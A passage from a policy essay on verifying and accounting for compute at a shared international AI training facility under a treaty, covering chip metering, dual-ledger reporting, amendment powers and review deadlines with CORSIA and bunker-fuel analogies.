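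3. Outside metering. This would stop members from moving work across a line in the accounts without anyone noticing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work, and the auditor learns nothing about what the work is. That could check total use, but inspectors would need to see more to tell training from inference or one member's jobs from another's. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors access to training data, with logging and other restrictions to prevent leaks. The risk is espionage. Trager and colleagues warn that states may use inspections to learn technological secrets, as some apparently did through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

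4. Entries in both ledgers. The facility would report all its compute, and each member would report the part it ordered or shared in, so that reviewers could check one set of books against the other. A state that moved work to the facility would show it on a separate line of its national report, and could not present the drop at home as restraint. Within the allowance, the entry would be a memo item, as it is for bunker fuel, but any excess would count against the quota. Anyone adding up the national and facility reports would have to leave these lines out to avoid counting the compute twice. The reports would also reveal how much work each member was doing at the facility, which some governments would rather keep secret.

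5. Changes to the allowance only by the parties to the treaty. Governments moved CORSIA's baseline too, so it isn't enough to take the decision away from the facility's managers. States outside the facility need a vote, because they lose quota when the allowance grows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the power to modify it to the members of an Executive Council. That agreement would begin with only the United States and China, so other countries would have no say at first. The cost of leaving changes to the parties is speed. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that better training methods soon make any fixed threshold outdated, and want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act. A technical panel could have the power to lower limits at once, for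 the facility and everyone else, while only the parties could raise them. Governments might not want a panel to be able to idle machines that had cost them billions.

6. A dated review with a default. Without a deadline, governments have kept bunker fuels on the climate agenda for thirty years without deciding who is responsible for them. Here, if the parties had not renewed the allowance by the review date, it would lapse, and all the facility's compute would count against its members' quotas by share. The EU's exemption for longer flights has a similar default. Finke considers fixed time limits easy to verify but warns that developers could use the time before expiry to prepare for faster work, and that interested parties would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. States with no stake in the facility might also block renewal simply to see the allowance lapse. The interval is hard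 to choose. CORSIA's three-year cycle would be long enough for top training runs to grow about 90-fold at the historical rate, but few governments would pay for a computing centre if its allowance could disappear every year.
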